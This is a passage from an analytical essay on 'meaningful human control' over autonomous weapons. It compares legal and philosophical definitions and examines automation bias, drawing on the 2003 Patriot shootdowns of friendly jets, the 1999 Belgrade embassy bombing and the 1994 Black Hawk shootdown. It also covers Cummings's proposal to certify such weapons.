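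This argument is convincing as a criticism of ICRAC's wording, which puts the pilot and the Harpy's crew in the same position, but less convincing as a defence of current practice. A catapult stone lands within seconds, roughly where the crew aimed it, so they lose little by being unable to stop it. A newer version of the Harpy can search for up to nine hours, according to *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021), and in that time the enemy may move a radar next to a school or hospital. The ability to abort could therefore matter a great deal to the Harpy's crew. ICRAC's condition would be more reasonable if it became stricter as the weapon's search became longer and wider.

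Horowitz and Scharre note that only modern weapons have let commanders redirect or abort a projectile in flight. Because the law requires attackers to take feasible precautions, it may become harder to justify firing a weapon that nobody can recall when a recallable one would do the job.

Armed forces also do not always accept the autonomy that their weapons offer. An early version of the British Brimstone missile had only one mode, in which it searched for matching targets by itself. Amoroso and Tamburrini recount that this mode was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and that in 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a modified missile that would let a person select the target with a laser. Existing practice, which includes this refusal as well as the weapons that nobody questions, is good evidence of what soldiers can manage but does not establish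 what they ought to do.

### A means of complying with the law or a new legal principle

Horowitz and Scharre found two schools of thought about why human control matters. One treats it as a principle for designing and using weapons so that people can comply with existing law. That law is the same whether a soldier fires a rifle or activates a weapon that selects its own targets. The other school, which they call maximalist, holds that existing law is necessary but not sufficient, so a weapon without meaningful human control should be illegal even if people could use it in compliance with every other rule. Some maximalists add that the requirement was always implicit in the law, but nobody had to spell it out when all use of force needed direct human control.

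Suppose an autonomous weapon searches an empty desert and destroys a group of enemy tanks, harming nobody else. Someone who sees control only as a means of complying with the laws of war has no reason to object, but a maximalist may, because nobody decided to attack those particular tanks.

In its *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 13 May 2014*, Article 36 asked states to negotiate a treaty creating a positive obligation of control over individual attacks. It had already pressed the British government, which said both that existing law was sufficient and that it did not intend to build such weapons. Article 36 argued that if Britain thought existing law ruled the weapons out, it should say so and support a treaty that made this explicit, and that if Britain thought existing law allowed them, there was even more reason for a new rule.

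Article 36 also made a more philosophical argument, which starts from the moral judgements that proportionality requires. The law gets its authority partly from people who could break it and repeatedly choose not to, and it develops as they argue about what it requires. If machines made these judgements, the law would no longer rest on individuals' moral decisions, even if the machines' answers were good ones. This argument is probably the maximalists' best answer to Horowitz and Scharre, who ask what problem would remain if an autonomous weapon could meet every existing requirement.

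A new principle could do harm, however, if it took priority over the protection of civilians. CERL's *Magnifying human confusion*, a 2024 essay by the researcher Heather Roff, warns against preferring an unguided bomb or mortar to a more accurate autonomous system merely because a person pulls the trigger. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, proposes a limit that would prevent this: the requirement of control may add to the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, but it should not be interpreted to conflict with or weaken them.

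### Control in design, planning and use

Roff had helped develop the concept with Richard Moyes, the head of Article 36. Roff and Moyes (2016) named four elements of control in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for the Geneva talks. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. Its user should have accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the context. People should act while that information is still relevant, and there should be a way to intervene in time. Finally, people should be accountable to a certain standard.

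Roff and Moyes spread these elements over three periods. Before a war, engineers, buyers and trainers determine how predictable a weapon is and what its users will understand about it. During an attack, a commander weighs what the weapon is likely to do in a particular place and time against the risk of unwanted harm. Afterwards, investigators and courts hold people to account, and expecting this should make everyone more careful beforehand. The periods depend on one another. For instance, a Harpy crew cannot judge the risk to a civilian radar if the engineers never found out which civilian signals the weapon mistakes for hostile ones.

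The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* describes an imaginary strike in which a drone predicts that a vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds and asks its operator for permission to attack. The operator is still deliberating when the drone fires with one second left, killing six civilians. Judging human control by the operator alone overlooks whoever allowed the drone to fire without an answer.

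Roff and Moyes did not think that good design could replace judgement during war. They held that people must apply the law to each attack at the tactical level, the lowest of the three levels of military command, and that orders from higher up cannot substitute for this. A weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a person orders it to. But the law does not specify how far apart the targets of one attack may be or how long it may last. Roff and Moyes feared that armed forces would stretch the word "attack" to suit their weapons. A general might call a week of strikes across a province one attack and claim that a single order covered all of it.

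The Phalanx crew come closer to meeting this definition than ICRAC's, because either a person or another system may make the timely intervention, and "timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days. The Harpy remains a difficult case because, although it destroys one radar and so makes only one attack, every additional hour and square kilometre makes the result harder for its crew to predict. Roff and Moyes acknowledge that it may be difficult to specify in detail how much predictability or information is sufficient, and they regard the choice of threshold as political.

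### Five levels of control and a strict default

Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, doubt that any single formula fits every weapon. They criticise the Dutch government for locating control in the planning of an attack. Planning may be enough for a fixed, well-known target, but a loitering munition can meet circumstances the planners did not foresee. Forbidding all autonomy would be too strict because it would rule out Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, which protect people from incoming missiles and shells.

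Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore start from three purposes of human control. It should let people stop a malfunctioning weapon before it kills civilians. It should involve people closely enough for a court to hold them responsible for a crime. And it should ensure that a person, who is a moral agent, makes the decisions that affect people's lives. To achieve all three, Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt a five-level scale from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey.

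| Level | Who does what | When the proposal allows it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack. | By default |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses which to attack. | By default |
| 3 | A program selects targets and a person must approve them before the attack. | By agreed exception, for targets planned in advance or for places without civilians, such as the high seas or deserts |
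| 4 | A program selects and attacks targets, and a supervisor can override it. | By agreed exception, for purely defensive use against objects |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks targets without further human involvement. | Not allowed, unless the limits on time and area are so tight that the choice of target is reliably traceable to a person |

Every weapon would need control at level 1 or 2 unless states had agreed on an exception. Each exception would be an if-then rule based on what the weapon attacks and for what purpose, where it operates, and how it works. For example, if a weapon only defends against objects and operates in a sufficiently structured setting, a supervisor who can override it would be enough. Loitering, learning and operating in swarms would count against an exception because they make a weapon less predictable.

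The pilot's missile is at level 1 if it homes in on the aircraft that the pilot has selected. A salvo of missiles fired at a specific line of tanks is also at level 1, even if the missiles coordinate to avoid hitting the same tank. Phalanx, at level 4, could qualify for an exception, but the Harpy, at level 5, could not. These classifications match most people's reactions to the three attacks better than the earlier definitions do, but the approach requires states to agree on every exception. A state with a new weapon would have to persuade the others before using it at a lower level of control. The strict default is meant to impose this requirement, which is also a reason to expect military powers to resist it.

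A high level of control on paper does not guarantee that people exercise it well. An operator at level 2 who always picks the first suggestion differs little from the person pressing the button. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore also want operators to get understandable information about how the weapons process data and why they propose a target, and want training to cover how the weapons can fail.

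Wood (2026) argues that definitions of meaningful human control should not exclude weapons that operate without supervision, and calls some definitions "bans in disguise". Wood compares such weapons to an office thermostat. The person who sets it controls the temperature, although the device does the switching. If a more sophisticated thermostat cooled the room because its owner was wearing a thick sweater, and a visiting colleague became ill, Wood would say that the owner was in control but failed to think ahead. The example answers philosophers who think that a system under control should respond to people's moral reasons, a condition researchers have also applied to automated cars. Wood argues that commanders can likewise control a weapon by limiting its targets and conditions of use beforehand.

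The comparison with a thermostat works fairly well for a weapon sent into an empty stretch of sea. It works less well where an enemy has a reason to defeat the commander's expectations, for example by moving a radar next to a hospital, because a thermostat has no opponent trying to deceive it.

### Joint responsibility for a strike

Most of these definitions require someone to be accountable, but many people contribute to a modern attack. Miller (2025), a philosopher, argues that they can be jointly responsible. In Miller's example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb. A drone films the man, analysts conclude that he is laying a bomb, the commander gives the order, and the operator fires. Each person acts intentionally and expects their combined actions to achieve a shared end. Each is therefore responsible for their own action and, jointly with the others, for the man's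 death.

Armed forces can also create responsibilities by redesigning jobs, for instance by giving an analyst an explicit duty to check a machine's identification independently of the commander. If the analyst then confirmed that a school bus was a troop carrier without looking at the video, the analyst could be held responsible. Miller would make punishment depend partly on each person's contribution, with commanders generally liable for more, and would consider criminal liability for whole units.

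This partly closes the accountability gap. Commanders who deploy a weapon that they know, or should know, to be unpredictable share moral responsibility for what it does, even if nobody chose the target. Whether they are also legally responsible depends on the rules that states and armed forces write. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that making a state pay for the damage cannot replace convicting individuals, because compensation and punishment serve different purposes. Miller's proposal partly meets this objection by keeping individuals responsible. But if twenty people each made a small mistake, a prosecutor might find that no one's mistake amounted to a crime. Miller's proposal to hold units liable seems intended for such cases.

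Miller also considers how much supervision is enough. The easiest case is a supervisor who has the time and information to judge each target. In a mass attack by enemy aircraft, far from any civilians, nobody could judge each aircraft, but someone can still decide whether to start or stop the defence, and Miller thinks this may be sufficient. The hardest case is a single attacker close to civilians, when a supervisor could physically stop the weapon but has no time to make an informed judgement. Miller would sometimes allow the weapon even then, if the attacker would otherwise kill a very large number of innocent people, and would hold the commanders who deployed it responsible.

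Miller rejects weapons that nobody can override and finds it hard to see why anyone would design one. Scharre had already explained that a designer might do so because an enemy may jam the communications link. The case against such weapons must therefore depend on Miller's moral argument that only people can understand and act on moral principles.

### Whether the phrase is too vague to apply

Crootof imagines three states that all support meaningful human control. State X thinks it requires informed approval of every action the weapon takes, State Y thinks the power to veto is enough, and State Z is satisfied with the original programming. All three could sign the same declaration. Crootof thinks more detailed definitions would change what states argue about but not end the argument. If states adopted Horowitz and Scharre's components, for instance, they would still argue about what counts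 as an informed decision, sufficient information or proper training.

Nine years later the complaint was much the same. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), by the international lawyer Masoud Zamani, concludes that the concept has not yet produced a clear and enforceable standard. Zamani asks, for example, whether it would forbid a system that plans military operations in place of staff officers, or only require that someone be able to switch the system off. (Cummings's objection is different, since she doubts that people can exercise the control in question at all.)

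Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, blames the word "meaningful" for much of the failure to agree on rules. An armed force could satisfy it with a kill switch that nobody ever uses. Holland Michel proposes "mindful" control, in which the user is present, conscious and undistracted, and suggests that after an incident investigators could ask whether the user was attentive or trusted the machine uncritically. Those questions are useful, but Holland Michel also maintains that a mindful act cannot be rushed, and a pilot with seconds to decide has to rush. "Mindful" control therefore has the same problem as ICRAC's demand for time to deliberate.

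Defenders of the phrase reply that the law of war already contains undefined terms. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, gives "unnecessary suffering" as an example and describes meaningful human control as a way to approach the discussion, not a solution. Crootof adds that states often find it easier to accept a vague principle first and work out its content later. For example, they agreed that everyone has a right to life while disagreeing about abortion and capital punishment. Vague wording can also cover weapons not yet invented. Roff and Moyes treat the word "meaningful" mainly as a sign that states still have to define the control they want.

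This is a good defence of the phrase as a basis for negotiation. According to Roff's later essay, Moyes intended the phrase for that purpose, and privately called it a "political concept" for getting states to negotiate. The defence is weaker if the phrase is meant as a rule for soldiers, because an officer deciding whether to launch a Harpy cannot wait for states to work out what it means. Roff found in 2024 that the concept still had strong support but that the debate had not brought much clarity. All of these definitions exclude the person with the button, and nearly all accept the pilot's missile, but they leave unclear how large an area and how many hours a commander can reasonably judge in advance.

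## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the limits of human supervision

Under nearly every definition of meaningful human control, a defensive weapon may choose its own targets as long as a crew can watch it and switch it off. This assumes the crew would notice a mistake in time. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries, ground-based systems that shoot down aircraft and missiles, destroyed two friendly jets and killed three airmen while US Army crews were supervising them. British and American inquiries, and an Army psychologist who had studied Patriot for decades, recorded in unusual detail what the crews could see and do.

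### Why crews supervise defensive weapons

Scharre and Horowitz found that armed forces used weapons with a human supervisor "on the loop" to defend against attacks too fast or too numerous for a crew to approve each shot. Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis system shoot down aircraft and missiles, the Dutch Goalkeeper stops rockets and shells at shorter range, and Russia's Arena protects a single vehicle. Their 2015 list of countries with such systems has at least 30 entries, including Bahrain, Chile and New Zealand as well as the major military powers.

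Armed forces had used these weapons only to defend bases, ships and vehicles with people in them, and only against objects such as missiles, rockets and aircraft. The crew worked beside or inside the equipment, so they could shut it off by hand if the software failed or an enemy hacked it. But limiting the targets to objects does not protect the people inside an aircraft.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes Patriot's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and its computer is more likely to misidentify what it detects. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it issued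 guidance telling crews not to use the automatic mode.

That changed in the Gulf War of 1991, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles. Crews could not take part in each step of intercepting a Scud, so they switched to automatic mode. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no accidents, and the Army became convinced that it could rely on the automatic mode.

### The Tornado

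At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a radar symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They sent a radio signal to check whether it was a friendly aircraft and got no reply. They fired, and the missile killed both of the Tornado's crew instantly, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry. The Ministry of Defence's *Flight Lieutenant Kevin Barry Main and Flight Lieutenant David Rhys Williams* names the pilot and navigator.

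Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because of its flight path and its failure to reply to identification signals. The Army had programmed the computer to recognise anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and the criteria were so broad that a jet coming in to land could meet them. The Tornado did not reply because its identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit instruments did not show. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. Since the computer had already used the missing reply to classify the aircraft, the crew's check for a reply gave them no independent evidence.

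Someone else might have told the crew that the aircraft was friendly, but the battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, a term that here refers to the battery's isolation rather than to the weapon's autonomy. The inquiry thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with broken identification equipment if they had had a fuller picture of the airspace.

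The inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time at less than ten seconds. Neither account explains the difference, which matters because a crew might manage to radio a neighbouring battery in a minute but hardly in ten seconds.

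In the British account, the crew launched the missile themselves, so a person took the final step. Even so, their role was uncomfortably close to that of the person in Horowitz and Scharre's example who presses a button whenever a light comes on. They knew what the symbol meant and had made a check, but everything they knew about the object came from the system they were supposed to supervise.

US Central Command, which commanded American forces in the region, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. It found no negligence and disciplined nobody, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed the rules among eight contributory factors.

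### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had Patriot batteries put their launchers on standby. The computers stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This extra step was meant to give people a second look at each target.

On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq, returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's findings. One Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the headquarters that coordinated the batteries, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also detected the jet and concluded that it was a missile aimed at the battery. Each report made the people at all three sites more confident. But they all relied on Patriot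 equipment, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

Accounts differ on what happened next. The Post reports that the headquarters ordered the launch of two missiles. In Hawley's account, the officer in charge said "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. He did not know or had forgotten that they were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the inquiry as saying that the headquarters ordered the battery "to launch status", which fits Hawley's version better. The standby rule had added a human decision, but that decision triggered the launch because the system was in automatic mode.

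Hawley also disputes the published summary's account that the operators mistook White's jet for a missile. According to Hawley, radar interference had created a false track, and there was nothing where the computer showed a missile. The type of missile that Patriot fired switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. The seeker searched for a ballistic missile, found none, and homed in on White's aircraft, which happened to be nearby. If this is right, the crew may not have known that they had fired at an aircraft.

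An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because it thought he had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Central Command again disciplined nobody. The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then forbade them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence, and they did not fire again during the war.

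### How the Army came to rely on its crews to catch errors

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning the Army about the automatic mode. More than a decade later, a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003.

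In 2004 the head of the Army's air defence centre, Major General Michael Vane, asked for help with operators' vigilance. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley's team traced the accidents to what they called undisciplined automation. Designers had automated whatever they could and left the remaining tasks to the operators, without working out what those tasks were, whether people could do them, or how to train them.

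Operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. The Army assumed that operators would make up for this weakness but never tested whether they could. Training consisted largely of rote drills and did not incorporate the test results. After 1991 the Army had also shortened the training and staffed the crews with less experienced people. An Army board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too deadly for crews with so little training.

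Hawley therefore blamed the crews much less than the people who had designed the system, written its procedures and planned the training. The Army had required "positive human control" of its air defences for years, but nobody had clearly defined the phrase. In Hawley's experience, officials were satisfied with "a warm body" at the console. Horowitz and Scharre's definition also requires suitable design, testing and training. By that standard, the Patriot batteries of 2003 were not under meaningful human control, even though people were supervising them.

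The high proportion of friendly aircraft in the sky made the problem worse. During the invasion, American Patriot units fired at nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly jets. The Defense Science Board (2005) considered the missile defence a substantial success, but pointed out that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. That is more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. Patriot units shot down only about one in 20,000 of these flights, yet two of their 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, were mistakes. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, a computer can classify aircraft correctly almost every time and still produce a dangerous share of false alarms.

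The board thought a largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks but not the conditions in Iraq, and it recommended giving operators more control. It also described a third accident, in which an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

The Army added a feature to Patriot called Weapon Safe, which stops the system from firing until an operator explicitly consents, and so puts the operator back in the loop. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley recounts how his team built a demonstration course around repeated practice with difficult cases. The course went well, and units were able to buy the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to change its teaching methods and kept moving operators to other jobs before they had become expert.

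In a 2006 operational test of new Patriot software, crews shot down simulated friendly aircraft in circumstances much like those of the 2003 shootdowns. Better software and a new command post did not make up for inadequate training. Hawley wrote in 2017 that crews still made such errors in tests, particularly in unscripted situations they had not trained for.

### Experiments on automation bias

Hawley's team attributed the crews' part in the accidents to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Cummings, who had worked on decision aids for redirecting Tomahawk missiles, warned in 2004 that people under time pressure tend not to look for information that contradicts a computer's answer.

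Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning, from errors of commission, in which they follow its wrong advice. An operator who overlooks a real missile because no symbol appears makes an error of omission, and one who fires at a friendly jet because the screen shows a missile makes an error of commission. People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. When the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, according to Kahn and colleagues, its Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Teaching crews to distrust their computers would therefore prevent some accidents and cause others.

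In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how ordinary people handle this kind of advice. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants tried to identify an aircraft, then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experiment could therefore separate people's own judgement from the effect of the advice.

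The participants who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm's advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, apparently because they knew enough to feel confident but not enough to recognise its limits. Among those with the most knowledge and experience, the bias levelled off. Whether participants followed the advice also depended on the difficulty of the task, their general trust in AI and how competent the adviser was said to be. A brief introduction to a new system could therefore make a crew more biased than no introduction.

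The 2026 study gives some reason to expect military personnel to perform this task differently from the public. Horowitz and Kahn had seen no reason to expect a difference, which was part of their justification for surveying the public. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Of the 529 students they invited from a compulsory course, 236 completed the survey for a small amount of course credit. Compared with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, the cadets were less prone to automation bias, and their trust in the algorithm was closer to what its performance justified.

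West Point teaches all its cadets about working with AI, so this result is encouraging for those who think training can make supervision effective. But it does not show that the training made the difference, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. West Point also selects its students, and people who choose a military career may already differ from others their age. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, and no one's life depended on the answers. It measured how people weigh advice when they are paying attention, whereas a Patriot operator also has to stay alert through hours when nothing happens.

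Kahn and colleagues review research showing that people make more errors of automation bias with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. A crew whose system has been right a thousand times has good reason to trust it the next time, and so is less likely to catch a rare mistake. Improving the system may therefore reduce the total number of accidents but make its supervisors less useful.

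### Better training or too little time

One reading of this evidence is that supervision failed in 2003 because the Army did it badly. The Tornado shootdown supports this reading, at least if the crew had a minute to decide, as the British inquiry concluded. A working link to headquarters, narrower criteria for classifying a target as a missile and an instruction to wait would each have made the shootdown less likely. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also treats training, procedures and policy as causes of automation bias. It compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis to show that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways.

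The Navy had a similar accident in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s over the Red Sea. One hit a jet, whose crew ejected, and the other missed. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators called the incident entirely avoidable, found that the captain had "low situational awareness", and pointed to rushed training and failed equipment. A navy can correct these faults, but they closely resemble those that inquiries had identified in the Army two decades earlier.

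The other reading is that supervisors of a fast weapon cannot do what armed forces ask of them, however well trained they are. Hawley comes close to this view. He writes that people are very poor at watching an automated system for long periods and then stepping in at the right moment, and that expecting them to do so reliably is in many respects unreasonable. He is no longer sure what training would be adequate. The F/A-18 shootdown supports him to some extent, because people who believed that a ballistic missile was seconds away had little opportunity to question the information from three sites.

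The time available to decide varies with the threat, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Against an aircraft, or a supposed anti-radiation missile that is still a minute away, a crew with independent information can make a real decision, and requiring their consent before each shot seems worth the delay. Against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, Hawley accepts that requiring consent could overwhelm the crew and leave the people they protect undefended. He supports highly automated defences for such attacks, provided that users accept that the system can be wrong, develop real expertise with it, and can send it back for redesign when tests reveal a problem.

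In a salvo, supervisors may still be able to stop the weapon after a mistake, but they cannot judge each shot beforehand. People therefore have to protect friendly aircraft earlier, when they set the criteria for identifying a missile, plan the routes home and choose when to switch the system to automatic. Others had set the criteria and planned the Tornado's route before the aircraft appeared on the Patriot crew's screen.

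## The Belgrade embassy, the Black Hawk shootdown and Cummings's case for certification

Cummings begins by asking which tasks engineers should leave to people and which they should give to machines when they design a complex system. Her answer depends on how uncertain the task is. In her 2019 article for Technology and Society, she compares two American attacks that killed the wrong people. In 1999 a bomber struck a building in Belgrade that planners had chosen weeks earlier. In 1994 fighter pilots shot down two helicopters they had only just found on radar. The official inquiries cover both attacks in much more detail than her short accounts, and they support some of her conclusions better than others.

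### The Chinese embassy

In the spring of 1999, while NATO was bombing Yugoslavia over its repression in Kosovo, the CIA proposed attacking the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which helped equip the Yugoslav military. The agency had the street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but a guided bomb needs coordinates, and none of the three maps that officers consulted showed the building. This account comes from the *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), in which CIA director George Tenet explained the error to Congress.

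An intelligence officer then estimated the directorate's position. According to the *State Dept. Report on Accidental Bombing of Chinese Embassy*, which an American envoy presented in Beijing that June, the officer started from two hotels and a party headquarters with known addresses about a mile to the east. The officer drew parallel lines from them to Bulevar Umetnosti, wrongly assuming that house numbers on parallel streets lined up. The US military teaches this method for finding distant points on land, and it gives only an approximate position. It led the officer to the Chinese embassy, some 300 metres from the directorate (Cummings says about 500 yards).

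Several checks should have caught the mistake. The CIA reviewed the proposal in three meetings, but nobody asked how the officer had located the building. The military's databases, including its no-strike list, still showed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996, about four miles away. Reviewers at the American command in Europe compared the coordinates with a database, but a mapping analyst had already entered those coordinates there, so this check could only confirm the error. Nobody consulted the American officials who had visited the new embassy.

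One intelligence officer remembered that the directorate was a block away, and on 4 May he telephoned the task force in Naples to say so. That evening he found information that tended to confirm his suspicion, but he left for a training course without passing it on. On 7 May he learned that the building was on that night's target list and called Naples again. The aircraft was already on its way, and the people in Europe understood him to mean that the building was still a legitimate target even if it was not the headquarters. At about midnight a B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs. The bombs hit the building they were aimed at, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring at least 20 other people.

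The inquiries support Cummings's view that the crew had little meaningful control. Hamre (1999), the deputy defence secretary, said in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999* that the crew could not have seen a flag at night from that height and did exactly what they had been told. He traced the error to the officials who prepared the target. Those who approved it did not question its location, because they normally took locations for granted. People controlled this attack by choosing and approving the target, but did so badly. The embassy could still have been saved after approval if the information from the officer with doubts had reached a commander, and he had three days, not seconds, to pass it on.

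### The two Black Hawks

After the 1991 Gulf War, a coalition kept Iraqi aircraft out of northern Iraq to protect the Kurds. On 14 April 1994, two US Army Black Hawk helicopters were carrying American, British, French and Turkish officers and Kurdish representatives through this no-fly zone. Two US Air Force F-15s arrived to check that the zone was clear. Their pilots mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi Hinds, Soviet-designed attack helicopters, and shot both down, killing all 26 people on board.

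The crew of an American radar aircraft (AWACS) controlling flights in the area knew about the Black Hawks. The F-15 pilots twice reported unknown contacts, but nobody told them that friendly helicopters were there. The most detailed review, *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) by the GAO, Congress's audit office, describes how the pilots also tried to identify the helicopters electronically but did not get a consistent reply. The president of the Air Force's investigation board blamed a wrong code in the helicopters' equipment. A later Air Force analysis found that the F-15s should have received a reply anyway, but could not establish why they had not.

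The pilots then had to identify the helicopters by sight. The lead pilot looked for three to four seconds, and his wingman looked for two to three seconds from further away. The board concluded that the pilots, at their speed, height and distance, were unlikely to have seen the helicopters' markings. The Black Hawks had fuel tanks mounted where a Hind carries weapons. The wingman had not positively identified the helicopters, but did not tell the lead pilot so when asked. He later told the GAO that they should have made another pass.

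Cummings presents the shootdown as a case in which pilots who saw a moving target as a threat had little time to make a good decision. But the officials who ran the operation told the GAO that the helicopters threatened nobody and that there was no need for haste. One of them said the F-15s could have flown back to Turkish airspace, refuelled and returned before the helicopters could leave the no-fly zone. Standing orders, meant to slow things down, required pilots to report any unidentified aircraft to an officer on the AWACS who had authority to stop an attack. The F-15 pilots did not contact him. The operation's commander attributed their hurry partly to rivalry with F-16 pilots, who had made the operation's only previous shootdown by a fighter, and two F-16s were due in the area 10 to 15 minutes later.

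This makes the incident weaker evidence against real-time control than Cummings suggests. The pilots had minutes available but decided in seconds, and a second pass or a radio call would probably have saved 26 lives. The incident better supports her broader claim that people make fatal errors even with several safeguards in place. She cites an investigation that counted 130 human errors behind the accident.

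It is hard to say whether a machine would have done better. Rivalry would not have influenced software, but a weapon that relied on the same electronic check might also have failed to get a steady reply, and one that identified aircraft by shape would have had to distinguish fuel tanks from weapons. The information that could have prevented the attack was on board the AWACS. One of the military's first corrections was to add the helicopters' flight times to the daily schedule that pilots read.

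### Approving the target and certifying the weapon

Supporters of meaningful human control might be satisfied if a person launches the weapon, but that person may be 4,000 miles from the target, and Cummings thinks this hardly counts as meaningful. They might instead want someone to watch the weapon until impact and be able to abort. In her view, people are likely to fail at this task. Even a fully attentive person needs about half a second to notice a problem and react. Some weapons send back pictures as they fall, so a pilot might notice that the target is wrong, but the pilot would have little time to do so and would also be worrying about enemy missiles.

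For a fixed target such as a building, which others have already chosen and approved, the pilot's main job is to bring the weapon to the right point in the sky. Cummings concludes that people exercise the most meaningful control at final approval, and that a missile can do the rest. Her example is the Tomahawk cruise missile, which navigates by comparing the scene below with stored digital maps and can strike within metres of a target over 1,000 miles away. It costs about $1 million and does not use machine learning. She thinks a Tomahawk is a better choice than a pilot for attacking a well-mapped building.

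Cummings generalises this into two layers of certification. In the strategic layer, a person decides whether a target is legitimate and under what conditions it remains so. In the design layer, the weapon has to identify and attack that target "with better than human odds", and respond better to unexpected events while keeping to the rules of engagement.

One accident that Hamre described to Congress shows why the response to events matters. In the same air campaign, a guided bomb was homing in on a railway bridge when a passenger train reached the point of impact. The bridge was the intended target, and the weapon worked as designed. Cummings imagines a future weapon that could detect a child in the last seconds of an attack and steer itself to a less harmful place. She argues that armed forces would be obliged to use such a weapon if tests proved it better than people.

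Cummings would require both the companies that make the weapons and the armed services that buy them to certify that a weapon is safe to use and well protected against hacking. The certification would follow international standards, which do not exist yet. She also wants to end what she describes as a US policy of indemnifying weapons manufacturers against battlefield accidents. A company that does not pay for its product's failures has less reason to look for them. Ending the indemnity might also narrow the accountability gap.

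The effect would be limited, however, because manufacturers could be liable only when the weapon itself was at fault, and the bombs that hit the embassy worked properly. A certificate might even protect a manufacturer, which could argue in court that its weapon had passed every required test. Cummings's proposal would therefore work best if courts treated certification as a minimum standard and still asked whether the manufacturer had known of other dangers.

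### Machine vision and generative AI

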